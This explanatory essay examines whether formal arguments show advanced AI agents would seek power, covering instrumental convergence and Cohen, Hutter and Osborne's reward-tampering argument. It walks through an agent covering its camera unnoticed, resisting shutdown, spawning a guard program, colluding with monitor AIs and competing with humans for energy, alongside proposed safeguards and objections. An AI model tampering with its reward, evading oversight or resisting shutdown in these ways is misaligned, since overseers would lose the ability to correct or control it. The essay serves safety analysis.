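# Do formal arguments show that advanced AI agents would probably seek control, or only that they might?

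## What it means to say that an AI agent would seek control, and that this is likely

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions based on the results it expects. A chess program that picks the move most likely to win is an agent, and so is a language model when developers put it inside software that turns a user's objective into a plan and carries it out. Since 2008, several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that sufficiently capable agents, almost regardless of their goals, would try to gain control of things their designers never meant them to control, including the feedback they receive, their off switch, money and computers, and in the worst case the future of humanity.

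Writers disagree about how much these arguments prove. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, list Roman Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marvin Minsky among those who hold that AI systems would behave dangerously unless their programmers did an exceptionally good job. Critics reply that the arguments so far show only that this could happen. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a leading informal argument and a leading mathematical one, and concludes that neither gives good reason to expect agents to seek power on a scale that would permanently end human control. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes an intermediate position. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he does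 not defend the whole argument from there to catastrophe and is unsure how much weight to give it.

"Seek control" covers several quite different behaviours, and "would" can mean anything from "might" to "almost certainly will".

### Reward, policies and averages

Many of the formal arguments concern reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward as feedback, and gradually changes so as to collect more of it. The reward provision is the physical process that produces and delivers the reward, which may be a person at a keyboard, a sensor or a cable. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over actions, so the choice of action can be partly random.

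Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. A nurse gives it 10 points if the medicine arrives promptly, 6 if it arrives late and none if it never arrives. The lift is fast but breaks down on half of all days, so a policy of taking the lift earns 10 points half the time and none the other half, an average of 5. The ramp is slow but never fails, so a policy of taking the ramp always earns 6. If the robot follows the policy with the highest average, it takes the ramp. This average, in which each result is weighted by its probability, is called expected reward.

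The ramp's points also come later, and designers often make later points count for less by using a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The smaller the factor, the more weight the agent gives to immediate reward. If the delay halved the value of the ramp's 6 points, they would count as 3, and the lift would score higher with 5.

We can now replace the nurse's points with a number for how much the agent values each outcome, called a utility. An agent that always picks the action with the highest average utility is an expected-utility maximiser. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that picking the policy with the highest expected reward is a special case of this principle. Reward is something the robot receives, whereas a utility can attach to anything, including whether patients get their medicine on days when nobody enters any points. Whether a system trained on reward ends up aiming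 at the reward, the task or something else is contested, and cannot be settled from these definitions.

### Why different goals would call for the same means

Now suppose that on half of all days a technician turns the robot off before it reaches the ward. Taking the ramp then earns the robot 6 points half the time and nothing otherwise, so the average drops to 3. If the robot could block the technician's door beforehand without losing any points, the average would go back up to 6. This is true even if the robot has no wish to survive. It is also true if the robot carries linen or meals instead of medicine, and the argument's central point is that the result doesn't depend on which of these goals the robot has.

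Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, clarify their goals and protect them from change, protect themselves, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk on the paper, later put online as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot. Unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and take resources from others, because it can't play chess when it is off and would play better with more computers. By 2016 he had reduced the argument about self-protection to one sentence, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

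The nephew's version assumes an agent that works out what serves its goal and then does it. Omohundro expected advanced systems to become agents of this sort because he thought a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove weaknesses that made it waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by their own lights. A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann shows more generally that an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility is open to losses of this kind, with nothing gained in return.

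The theorem is sound, but it is unclear how strongly it would push a real system to become an expected-utility maximiser. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, people are not expected-utility maximisers. They fall for extended warranties, but they mostly avoid losing money to the same trick repeatedly. A machine that avoided such losses about as well would gain little from removing its last inconsistencies. It might even judge the change dangerous, since a strict maximiser gives up anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. Armstrong and colleagues add that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function, if the function is complicated enough, so we can predict very little from calling an agent an expected-utility maximiser unless we also assume something about its utility function. Tarsney, who builds his own analysis on expected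 utility, is sceptical of the argument that optimisation must produce such agents. He adopts the assumption because it is the standard account of how to choose means sensibly, and it is probably best to treat it as an assumption that some real systems may not satisfy.

The idea is now generally called instrumental convergence, a name that comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with a final goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's thesis is that achieving any of several instrumental goals "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these instrumental goals, and he lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better cognition, better technology, and resources.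 He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue an instrumental goal without one, as people do when they file tax returns.

Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so great intelligence does not guarantee humane aims. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds the combination lopsided, because Bostrom counsels humility about what goals a superintelligence might have but not about how it would pursue them.

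That description of the thesis is fair, though Bostrom hedges it in places. Survival is useful only to an agent whose goal reaches some way into the future. Software that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy. An agent might change its own goals, for instance to make a promise believable. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to get and use them, or that faces rivals of similar strength. An agent that discounts the future steeply has less reason to invest in anything. Most of his alarming cases involve a superintelligence to which few of these limits apply. A superintelligence whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself, and people could count as both threats and resources.

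### Useful for a goal, or pursued by an agent

Bostrom defines instrumental convergence using two claims, and he takes the first to imply the second. Thorstad separates them. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. Many later authors define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, and then either assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

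An agent need not seek something just because it would be useful, since the agent can care about more than one thing. Thorstad gives the example that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he were sure of getting away with it. Suppose the hospital robot values good deliveries as before, but also counts obstructing a member of staff as a loss of 4 points. Blocking the technician's door is still as useful for deliveries as it was, raising the delivery score from 3 to 6. But subtracting the loss brings the total for blocking down to 2, compared with 3 for leaving the door alone, so the robot leaves it alone.

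A defender of the thesis can answer that the example works only because someone gave the robot the right second value, with enough weight. An agent with a single simple goal has little reason not to pursue whatever is useful for that goal. Armstrong and colleagues accept this, and say that general claims about utility maximisers tend to be true only of those with fairly simple goals. In 2014 they thought it reasonable to assume such goals, because human morality would be hard to encode in a computer. That reasoning fits an agent whose goals a programmer writes out by hand better than it fits a system that learns from a vast body of human text. Thorstad also objects that nobody may assume, without argument, that a superintelligent agent would need such crude instructions. The assumption therefore needs defending, though trained systems may still lack the right values or give them the wrong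 weights.

### Control over what?

In the narrowest sense, seeking control means seeking control of one's own reward. Omohundro described a chess robot that keeps an internal register of games won. If its utility function is to make the number in the register as large as possible, a small subprogram that adds to the register does better than any amount of chess. He compared this to the laboratory rats that pressed a lever wired to their pleasure centres and refused food. This is usually called wireheading or reward tampering, which means interfering with how reward is provided to get high reward without doing the intended task. In the hospital example, the robot would find a way to enter the nurse's points itself. Omohundro thought the problem depended on how designers formulated the utility function, and would disappear if they defined it by what they wanted to happen in the world. The 2022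 argument that an advanced agent would take over its own reward concerns this kind of control. If it is right, Omohundro's remedy is not readily available for a system that learns its goal from reward.

An agent that avoids shutdown or gathers resources gains power in a technical sense, the ability to achieve a range of goals, which the power-seeking theorems are meant to measure. Such power can be harmless. An agent with a charged battery has more of it than an agent with a flat one. As Thorstad observes, an agent may seek the best position to achieve its goals even when those goals are to benefit humanity or save the whales.

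Disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, is what people have in mind when they speak of catastrophe. The other two behaviours do not amount to it, since a robot that fakes its points may merely be broken, and a few people may be able to move one that blocks a door. Tarsney says the argument needs two more substantial premises to get from the claim that power is useful to an agent to the conclusion that catastrophe would follow. The first is that developers could not be very confident, before putting a new agent to use, that they had trained the tendency to seek power out of it. The second is that an agent with superhuman abilities that valued power as a means would endanger humanity, because its success would leave people powerless or because its final goals or methods would be ruinous. Thorstad questions how much power an agent would want. Most people want a salary,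 but few rob banks and hardly anyone sets out to rule the world, so evidence that an agent would want some power is weak evidence that it would want all of it.

### Four readings of "would"

The weakest reading of the claim is that an AI agent could seek control. Armstrong and colleagues regard it as nearly certain that Omohundro's drives could emerge in AI systems of ordinary design, since each step he describes helps the system with its original goal. They also report that critics kept proposing easy ways to remove the danger and that theorists found a flaw in each one. That record is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but someone can be nearly certain that the drives could emerge and still think it improbable that they will.

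A second reading is that the conclusion is true for most goals in some specified set. Suppose the robot can finish the day in the ward, in the pharmacy or in a cupboard with its power off, and that its goal is equally likely to rank any of these endings highest. In two of the three cases, the robot has reason to stay on. Tarsney uses a more careful version of this idea, in which a means is convergent if a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. The randomness represents our ignorance about what the agent wants. But engineers do not choose goals at random, and the two-thirds figure describes only the list of endings. It gives a probability for an actual robot only if there is some reason to think that training is roughly equally likely to produce a goal favouring each ending.

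On a third reading, the claim is that AI agents would probably seek control if the stated assumptions hold. Much of the formal work reaches conclusions of this kind, often from substantial assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues found several unstated assumptions in Omohundro's argument, including that realistic agents are similar enough for one claim to cover nearly all of them, and that their drives would be strong enough to override everything else. Stating an assumption makes a prediction less sweeping, because it no longer covers futures in which the assumption fails, but it also makes the prediction more likely to be true.

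The last reading is about overall probability, which is the chance of the outcome after accounting for uncertainty about every assumption. A conclusion can be very likely in the conditional sense but unlikely overall. For example, suppose takeover is 90% likely if an argument's assumptions all hold, and there is a 10% chance that they do. Out of 100 possible futures, the assumptions hold in 10, and takeover happens in 9 of those. If takeover never happens in the other 90, its overall probability is 9%.

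The "if" in that last sentence matters a great deal, because the argument doesn't cover those 90 futures. If takeover also happens in a tenth of them, by some route the argument does not describe, the total is 18%. If it happens in half of them, the total is 54%. Showing that an assumption is doubtful therefore lowers only this argument's contribution to the total. To call takeover unlikely, a critic also needs a view about how agents behave when the assumption is false. A proponent who has proved the 90% needs such a view too, as well as a defence of the assumptions, before calling takeover likely.

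## The argument that an advanced agent would take over its own reward

Omohundro thought a chess robot would stop faking its score if its designers defined its goal by what they wanted to happen in the world. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this remedy does not help an agent that has to learn its goal from feedback. They conclude that an idealised agent that learns about its goal only through observation can never separate a message from what the message is about. If people send it a large reward to signal that something in the world has pleased them, it may infer that sending the reward was what pleased them. No observation can prove this inference wrong, so the agent has a reason to take control of the equipment that delivers the reward.

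Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at the University of Oxford, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, also wrote a popular article, which The Decoder republished. In it they conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. Their argument rests on six assumptions.

### A box, a camera and two explanations

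The argument starts with a hypothetical magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means as good as possible. The box is there to set aside a separate problem, that people find it very hard to say or measure exactly what they want. Its measurement is assumed to be perfect, so if an agent that receives the number as its reward still goes wrong, a badly chosen measure can't be the cause. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen says he is not keen on the term "specification gaming", a common name for exploiting loopholes in an objective, because it suggests that more careful thought would have closed the loophole.

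The number on the box still has to reach the agent, so a camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. One interviewer asked why we couldn't simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answered that he had seen no convincing way to turn that instruction into a program that picks actions accordingly, though he did not claim it was impossible. Replacing the camera with a feed of economic statistics would not help either, because physical equipment would still have to carry the statistics to the agent.

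The agent also has to learn how its actions affect the reward, because nobody can write out the complete rules of the real world as programmers can for chess. Two models fit its record so far. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera reads. ("Distal" means far from the agent's computation, and "proximal" means close to it.) Suppose the box has shown 0.61, 0.64, 0.60 and 0.66 over four days, with nothing in front of the lens. The camera read the same four numbers, and the agent received them as reward. Both models fit these data perfectly, and a thousand more days like these would not favour either.

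The two models make different predictions only for situations that have not yet come up. The agent could create such a situation by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.66. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.66 and the proximal model predicts 1. The reward will be 1, because the equipment passes on whatever number the camera records. This result refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent plans to keep a 1 in front of the camera.

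A fair test will always show that the reward is the number that arrives, because the agent's program treats that number as the reward. If something can come between the box and the camera, the explanation the designers wanted the agent to learn is false. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the same problem with more ordinary equipment. Its agent gets a reward when its camera detects a smiling person, and the corresponding test is to glue a photograph of a smile to the sensor.

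Showing the agent the trick in advance would not give it evidence against the proximal model. If trainers sometimes covered the camera themselves and pressed a button to signal that the reward on those occasions did not count, a slightly longer proximal model would also fit the record, namely that the reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen told Hear This Idea that moves like this might still make the proximal model so complicated that an agent would give it little weight from the start, and that he would like people to investigate this.

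### Six assumptions

Cohen restates the paper's assumptions and defends each one in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, whose title refers to his estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe. In the order in which the argument uses them, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about how an unknown environment works at least as well as a human would. People can think of the proximal model, so the agent will think of it too.
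2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding. An agent that has both models in mind will therefore consider testing them.
3. An advanced agent is unlikely to have a large inductive bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one. An inductive bias is a tendency to find some hypotheses more plausible than others before any evidence comes in. Without a large one, the proximal model stays plausible enough to be worth testing.
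4. An experiment that would tell the two models apart is possible, and its cost is small according to both of them. The agent therefore runs the experiment, which refutes the distal model.
5. If we cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, then it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough range of actions. So there is probably some course of action that would give the agent lasting control of its reward.
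6. Where a game can be won at all, a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to be able to beat an opponent that plays less than optimally. So people who try to stop the agent will probably lose.

Four of the six assumptions contain "likely", "unlikely" or "probably", so the conclusion would be likely rather than certain even if all six were true. The argument also depends heavily on the meaning of "sufficiently advanced". In Cohen's essay it means capable enough to take over the world if it wanted to, which makes the last assumption close to true by definition. He does not claim that an AI at merely human level would be dangerous in this way. Someone who doubts that an AI could ever outwit humanity disagrees with the prediction that anyone will build an agent the argument applies to, rather than with the argument itself.

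Cohen supports the assumption about forming hypotheses with two examples. An agent that talks to a depressed patient could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it was at least as good at working out what caused the depression and what might relieve it. An agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each, has to spend the first rounds of every game finding out what raises the score if it is to do well. *General agents need world models* proves that, in environments an agent can observe completely, the agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently varied set of goals. This result supports part of what Cohen needs. He also needs the agent's model to include the route by which reward arrives, and some critics deny that an agent trained on reward would aim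 at reward at all.

Cohen says that the assumption about inductive bias does not hold for every agent. For a program that has only ever seen chess boards, the hypothesis that it gets reward for winning at chess is short. The rival hypothesis is that it is on a planet where a computer simulates chess games and a memory cell in that computer records who won. This hypothesis takes far more to specify, so the program would reasonably ignore it.

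Cohen expects things to be different for an agent that does economically useful work, because it already needs a detailed model of computers, cameras and people, and the proximal model adds little to that. Designers can sometimes avoid the need for such a detailed model by reducing a real problem to a small artificial world, as they did with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But Cohen thinks that very advanced agents would be better than people at finding these useful small problems, which would leave people with little reason to confine an agent to one. He also compares an agent that dismisses the proximal model without evidence to a dogmatic person, and expects its dogmatism to make it perform worse elsewhere. This part is less convincing, since an agent could presumably have one strong prejudice about its reward and be open-minded about everything else. He can fairly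 say, though, that nobody has shown how to install exactly that prejudice.

An agent that can only produce text has a narrow range of actions, but it may be able to persuade people to give it more. Cohen cites a 2002 role-play in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk someone playing its operator into giving it wider access to the world. Two out of three people agreed, although they had expected that nothing he said would sway them. Three conversations are thin evidence, but they suggest that the limits of a text-only agent depend partly on who reads the text.

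### When a test is worth making

We can see how the assumptions about testing work together by putting numbers on them. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 0.3 before any test. Covering the box with paper costs 0.1 points of reward, because the agent has to stop useful work for a moment. If the proximal model is right, controlling the signal will gain the agent an extra 0.01 points at each of the next 1,000 steps, or 10 points in total. If the distal model is right, the test gains nothing. The expected value of the test is then

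0.3 × 10 − 0.1 = 2.9 points,

so an agent that maximises expected reward makes the test.

Now suppose the agent initially gives the proximal model a probability of only 0.001. The test is then worth 0.001 × 10 − 0.1 = −0.09 points, so the agent does not run it. It keeps trying to raise the number on the box, as the designers wanted, and never learns that its explanation of the reward is wrong. With these numbers, the break-even probability is 0.01, so an agent skips the test only if it is more than 99% sure of the distal model.

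The assumption about inductive bias concerns the difference between 0.3 and 0.001, and the assumption about cheap experiments concerns the 0.1. The assumption about rational learning is also needed, because the agent has to act on a calculation like this one. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it cares about only the next 5 steps, control of the signal is worth 0.05 points rather than 10, and the test is worth 0.3 × 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.085 points even to the agent that takes the proximal model seriously.

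The test has to be inconspicuous as well as quick, because the agent could lose its future reward if somebody notices. Suppose the agent is already earning 0.99 points a step, so it would earn 990 points over the next 1,000 steps. If there is a 1 in 300 chance that somebody notices the paper and switches the agent off for good, the test reduces the agent's expected reward by another 3.3 points, and the test's value falls from 2.9 to −0.4.

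Cohen replies in his essay that the relevant test is the one that would require the agent to give up the least. Anyone who says that every test would require it to give up a lot is making a claim about an enormous number of possible actions, and he doubts that human operators will have the power and brilliance to rule them all out. This is persuasive for an agent that sends messages, runs programs and deals with many people, but less so for one with a handful of possible moves. Cohen agrees that a chess program would struggle to run such an experiment using only its pawns.

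### From a secure camera to a contest for energy

After the test, the agent plans to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Taping the paper to the lens would work poorly, because the next person to walk past would take it down and probably turn the agent off. In the interview with Hear This Idea, one of the hosts objected that hacking its own computer and setting the reward to its maximum would be much easier for the agent than taking over the world. Cohen agreed, but replied that an agent doing only this would expect people to shut it down soon afterwards, so on any model of the world it would get more reward by also making sure that nobody could interfere. He also expects few half-finished takeovers that could serve as warnings, because an agent that revealed its plan early would lose its future reward.

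Even with people out of the way, the agent can always make the camera a little safer. Cohen and Hutter mention asteroids and cosmic rays among the remaining dangers. Suppose better defences reduce the agent's risk of failing to receive the maximum reward for the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. If the agent gets one point a second when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, the improvement adds about 28 million points on average. Energy isn't part of the reward, so the agent has no reason to save it. People need energy to grow food, and Cohen and Hutter conclude in the article in The Decoder that we would be competing with the agent "for every joule of usable energy on Earth".

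For this step to hold, the agent must not only prefer reward but also add it up over a very long future and gain from every reduction in risk, however small. The assumptions about the range of actions and about beating weaker opponents imply that the agent can get the energy. If it could not, the agent would still want to secure the camera, but it might do better by continuing to please the people who control the power supply.

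Cohen acknowledged in the interview that the distal model can lead to power-seeking too. An agent convinced that its reward depends on the number on the box might take control of a lot to make the world better and keep it that way. The result would be good, by the definition of the box. If the reward instead came from a person typing in how satisfied they were, an agent with the distal model would have to consider that a takeover might not satisfy that person. The proximal model, by contrast, removes any connection between the agent's success and how people fare.

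Cohen considers two ways of holding such an agent back, and thinks both would fail. One is an off switch that the agent does not take into account in its plans, and so has no reason to disable. In his essay, he argues that the agent could start a second program to guard its reward, and turning off the agent would not stop that program. The other is to have somewhat less advanced AI agents watch over the most advanced one. If the guards also learn from reward, he argues, the assumptions apply to them as well, and the advanced agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, which they would have no reason to refuse. This argument holds only if the guards have themselves come to aim at control of their reward, and it does not cover guards of a different design.

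### Earlier work on agents that alter their inputs

The idea that a reward-seeking agent might prefer a false signal goes back at least to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011), who imagined a device called a delusion box. An agent can use it to change its observations before receiving them, so that it seems to be getting the highest possible reward. Formally, the box is a function that takes each observation and returns another of the agent's choosing. In the magic box story, the sheet of paper in front of the camera serves the same purpose.

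Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises Ring and Orseau's arguments about four kinds of agent. Three would use the delusion box: an agent that seeks reward, one that tries to reach a goal as quickly as possible, and one that tries to predict its observations. The last would use it because the box's observations are easier to predict than the world's, as Hibbard later explained in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The fourth kind, an agent that seeks knowledge, would not consistently use the box. The arguments start from the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, much as Cohen and his colleagues start from the probability of the proximal model. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are in formal language but are not complete proofs.

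Ring and Orseau assume that agents have a device for altering their observations, and ask which agents would use it. Cohen and his colleagues (2022) add an account of how an agent would come to tamper. Their agent starts out not knowing whether altering its observations would increase its reward, and they argue that it would have a reason to find out.

Other research tries to design agents that have no incentive to tamper with their reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, which is the rule or program that turns information about the world into a reward, or it can corrupt the information that goes into it, as in the example of the sheet of paper. To illustrate the first kind, the paper describes a real bug in some versions of *Super Mario*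 that lets a player run any program by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set the score directly.

To analyse these cases, they draw causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for the reward it tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that matters. Arrows lead from causes to effects. They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would increase the reward it observes. So the agent can have such a goal only if an unbroken chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through the thing in question, to the reward.

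Suppose the rule for awarding points is stored in a file on the hospital robot's computer. The robot can change the file, and the file determines the points, so the chain from the robot to its points is unbroken. The robot could gain by rewriting the rule so that every delivery earns 1,000 points. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes one way to break the chain, called current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The robot scores every plan by today's rule, including plans that would change the file tomorrow. Under today's rule a delivery is worth 10 points however the file later changes, so the robot gains nothing by rewriting it.

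Everitt and colleagues describe a second set of principles for preventing tampering with inputs, and say that the two sets together can remove both incentives to tamper, however capable the agent becomes. Their method suits this purpose because a missing chain of arrows in a diagram proves that an incentive is absent. But an arrow only means that one thing may affect another, so the diagrams can't prove that an incentive is present, or show that an agent designed without these principles would probably tamper.

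Hutter is an author of both papers, although one describes designs that remove the incentive and the other warns that advanced agents would act on it. In his essay, Cohen says the solution to input tampering works only if designers can give the agent a perfect model of its environment in advance, which nobody can do for the real world. He also thinks tampering with the reward function is not a real problem for an agent that plans with a model of the world and already has its reward function, since it doesn't need to model that function as something it could change. If he is right about input tampering, the 2021 paper shows that the incentive can be removed in principle but leaves it in place for the agents that worry him.

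### Designs that would escape the argument

The conclusion depends on all six assumptions, so it would not apply to a design that reliably breaks one of them. Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches (myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning) and describe their main concerns about each.

A myopic agent maximises reward over a short period, such as the next few steps or the next hour. This undermines the assumption that the agent loses little by experimenting, because a test takes up a larger share of the time it cares about. Steep discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 a step, rewards more than 1,000 steps away contribute about 0.004 of the 100 points possible over the whole future, so the agent has almost no reason to defend a camera against comets. Cohen worries about how far the period could safely be extended.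 An agent rewarded for one hour might break the clock to prevent the hour from ending. He also expects many developers to want agents that plan over long periods.

In an earlier design, Cohen combined myopia with physical isolation. A human operator sits in a sealed room with an AI that can only display text, and rewards it for useful answers. Sensors end the session if anything threatens the seal, and the AI is designed to pursue only reward it receives before the session ends. This challenges the assumption about the range of actions, because it may be possible to show that nothing the AI does can affect the outside world in time to affect its reward. The AI might still flatter or mislead the operator, and its answers are useful only if the operator can understand them. Cohen admits in his essay that the arrangement would be "a bit of an ordeal to set up", and he doubts that many developers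 would bother unless the law required it.

A risk-averse agent violates the assumption that the agent tests whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Cohen's version keeps a set of models that all explain the past reasonably well, and judges each plan by the model that predicts the lowest reward for it. Suppose all of its models predict 0.7 points for ordinary work. The proximal model predicts 1 point for covering the camera, but another model predicts that people would object and the reward would be 0. The agent goes back to work because 0 is lower than 0.7.

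When all the options look bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act in its place, and Cohen says it will eventually do at least as well as the mentor. How much better it can do depends on how pessimistic the designers make it. The design is highly idealised. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he was having trouble making a pessimistic learner work in practice. He was encouraged, though, by RAMBO, a system of competing neural networks that other researchers had developed independently.

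In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes human behaviour instead of receiving rewards. It assumes that people act in pursuit of some goal, tries to infer that goal, and then pursues it. The same ambiguity arises, because people may have acted as they did because it was good for them or, on a proximal reading, because it caused human-like actions to appear in the agent's records. An agent that settled on the proximal reading would take over the machine that keeps the records. Cohen thinks it somewhat more plausible in this case that the agent would dismiss the proximal reading from the start, which would violate the assumption about inductive bias. If the agent did not dismiss it, he expects the same problem.

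In the essay, Cohen adds an approach that he had overlooked in the paper. An agent could stop seeing its reward, know that it has stopped, and still try to maximise the reward it would have received. It could not then use the sheet of paper as a test, because it would never see the result, so it would keep giving some weight to both models. Cohen expects a very capable agent to act on both, by putting a protected 1 in front of the camera and also using vast resources to raise the number on the box. That might be good for us, since by stipulation the number on the box rises only if the world improves. But the agent could no longer learn more about its goal, and Cohen expects most developers to want agents that keep learning.

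Cohen likes imitation learning best. An imitator predicts what a person would do in a situation and then does it. It does not choose actions to raise a reward, so it falls outside the argument rather than breaking a particular assumption. Cohen points out that no human has ever taken over the world, so doing so would be a glaring mistake for an accurate imitator. He acknowledges that other safety researchers are less confident about advanced imitators. His main concern is that people will not be satisfied with machines that only match human abilities.

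### Staying close to a trusted policy

Quantilization is a compromise between imitating people and maximising reward. A quantilizer imitates a person doing better than usual, for example by choosing at random from the best tenth of what the person might do, as measured by reward. If designers use the best trillionth instead, the agent can do far better than people usually do while still choosing only actions that a person might conceivably have taken. Because a quantilizer does not simply maximise expected reward, it will not necessarily run a test just because doing so would increase that reward. Cohen therefore counts it among the designs that break the assumption about rational learning, but he worries that the limit on what it can achieve may be low.

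A more technical problem is that the agent has only a learned imitation of the person. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible predictor will give some small probability to many actions because it can't rule them out. Suppose a real person would follow a bizarre, high-reward plan once in 10²⁰ times. If the imitation were perfect, the plan would make up at most one part in 100 million of the best trillionth, and the quantilizer would hardly ever choose it. But if an uncertain imitation gives the plan a probability of one in a million, the plan more than fills the best trillionth. The quantilizer then chooses it every time and is in effect a maximiser.

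The problem matters in practice because developers use a similar method to train language models. They begin with a model that imitates human text and train it further on reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each action, we take the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's, and then average the results, weighted by the new policy's probabilities. If the new policy always takes a single action, the divergence is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the old policy gave to that action.

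With a perfect imitation, the divergence for the bizarre plan would be about 46, the natural logarithm of 10²⁰. The imitator's uncertainty about people reduces it to about 14, the natural logarithm of a million, so the agent receives a much smaller penalty for doing something no person would do. Cohen noted in his essay that OpenAI used such a penalty but set its strength to whatever gave the best performance, and he expected developers to relax it as reinforcement learning improved.

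Cohen had already designed an imitator that could avoid the problem. This pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible account of the person it imitates. Suppose one account of a nurse gives a 70% chance that she takes the lift and a 30% chance that she takes the ramp, while another gives 40% and 60%. The imitator would take the lift 40% of the time and the ramp 30% of the time. The remaining 30% of the time, it would ask the nurse to show it what to do.

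His later paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), applies this to the KL penalty. It proves that, with enough pessimism, keeping an agent close to the pessimistic imitator restrains it at least as strongly as keeping it close to the trusted person's actual policy would. The ordinary method in effect forbids only what the agent knows the person would never do, while the new one forbids anything the person *might* never do, so it rules out the bizarre plan even if the agent is unsure what people would do.

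The guarantee can be too strong to be useful. In an extreme case, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, so every policy is infinitely far from it and none is acceptable. The agent then has to keep asking for help, and the paper concedes that this continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

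## Objections to the assumptions about reward, and the replies

An agent needs restraints like these only if it would otherwise pursue its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner doubts that it would, arguing that reward changes how an agent behaves without necessarily becoming something the agent wants.

Cohen treats Turner's essay as an objection to the first of his six assumptions, that an advanced agent will form hypotheses as well as a person would. That assumption is easy to accept. Turner's essay is about something else Cohen's argument requires, that the agent will look for whatever produces reward and then pursue it.

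### What reward does during training

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The hospital robot would be one if it would rather leave the medicine in the pharmacy and get the nurse's points than deliver it and get none. The definition concerns the agent's choices, so it doesn't matter whether anything inside the agent represents reward explicitly.

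To see why training need not produce such an agent, suppose the robot's preference between the lift and the ramp depends on one adjustable number. The number starts at zero, which gives each route a probability of 50%. (The standard logistic function converts the number into a probability.) The robot takes the ramp and earns 6 points. A simple training algorithm then increases the number by a step size, times the reward, times the slope of the logarithm of the ramp's probability. With a step size of 0.1 and a slope of 0.5, the increase is

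0.1 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.3,

and the probability of taking the ramp next time rises to about 57%. The algorithm uses the 6, but the robot never has to see it, let alone want it.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations. He imagines a person who trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens habits such as grabbing things that look like rubbish. Later, the robot learns that it could press the button itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, but its training so far has given it no reason to want that. If it cares about rubbish, it has a reason to avoid the button, because it can foresee that pressing it would turn it into a robot that no longer collects rubbish.

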